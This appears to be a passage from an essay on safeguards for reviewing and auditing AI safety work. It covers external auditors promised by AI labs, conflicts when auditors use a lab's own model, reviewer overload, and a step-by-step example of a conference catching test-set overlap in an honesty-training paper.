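METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was more independent, because the participating companies had no right to approve its publication. But METR writes that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

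An outside team could also have a model search the internal messages for doubts about a test, then question the people who wrote them. The outsiders should choose the questions and see all the answers.

### The auditors due by the end of 2026

Outside checks may soon become more common. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

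Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that the underlying accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the gap is real. A firm could help design a company's safety controls and then audit them, or agree to a scope that leaves out the largest risks.

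Auditors may also use language models to read the evidence. If an auditor has Claude assess Anthropic's records, the audit loses much of the independence that Anthropic is paying for. Audit reports should therefore name the models the auditors used and state what the auditors could see and what they left out.

### The case for lighter safeguards

Reviewers' time is already scarce, and any safeguard that uses it makes the shortage worse. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite a study of five Elsevier journals where the share of invited reviewers who accepted fell from 43.6% in 2010 to 30.9% in 2017. ICML 2026 had about 87,000 reviews. If new safeguards added half an hour to each, reviewers would spend about 43,500 more hours, or almost 22 years of full-time work.

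Overloading reviewers may also attract more bad papers. Nguyen and colleagues describe a model by Liu and Tan in which reviews become less accurate as submissions increase. Acceptance then depends more on luck, so researchers with weak papers have more reason to submit, which adds to the load. A safeguard that leaves reviewers less time to read could make this worse.

Careful human review is also less reliable than people might hope. In a 1998 experiment with medical reviewers, which Porsdam Mann and colleagues also cite, the reviewers found an average of two out of eight planted weaknesses, and 16% found none. Later attempts to train reviewers produced only small improvements, which didn't last six months. A model that misses a quarter of planted errors can still be worth using if the human reviewers working with it miss different ones.

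Strict bans also give reviewers who break them, as many did at ICML, a strong reason to hide the violation from the area chair. For most papers, allowing model use with disclosure is therefore probably better than a ban the conference can't enforce.

These arguments are strongest for safeguards that every reviewer must apply to every paper. But the organisers can run a planted-error test once and use the results for thousands of papers. Heavier safeguards, such as outside investigators, make sense where a wrong approval could lead a company to release a dangerous model.

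### One safety paper, step by step

Suppose a university team submits a paper on a training method that makes a Qwen model more honest. The trained model answered 360 of 400 test questions honestly, or 90%, compared with 78% for the original. The authors used Claude to write their code. A conference could handle the paper as follows:

1. **Test the reviewing models.** Before the deadline, the organisers plant errors in other safety papers. They find that the GPT and Gemini reviewers are good at spotting contradictions but miss most omissions, and they tell the human reviewers to concentrate on what papers leave out.
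2. **Exclude models with a conflict.** The submission form asks which models the paper studies and which ones the authors used. The organisers exclude Qwen and Claude as official reviewers and choose GPT and Gemini.
3. **Get human opinions first.** Three people review the paper and disclose any use of a model. They can't see the official model reviews until they have submitted their own.
4. **Run the models.** Software removes hidden text and the authors' names and replaces "Qwen" with "Model A". Through a service that doesn't store the paper, each model lists up to ten objections, with the relevant passages and no overall score.
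5. **Check the objections.** GPT points out that 200 of the test questions may also be in the training data. A reviewer searches the authors' files and confirms it. The trained model answered 198 of those 200 honestly, but only 162 of the 200 new ones, or 81%. The original model scored 78% on both halves, so the improvement on new questions is 3 percentage points, not 12.
6. **Record a human decision.** After the authors reply, the area chair recommends rejection and names the overlap as the main reason. Gemini raised no serious objection, but the area chair gives this little weight because a reviewer can check GPT's objection and can't check Gemini's silence.
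7. **Keep the full record.** The authors receive both models' complete output and the prompts. The organisers publish the prompts after the decisions, and add the overlap to their collection of real flaws for testing next year's reviewing models.
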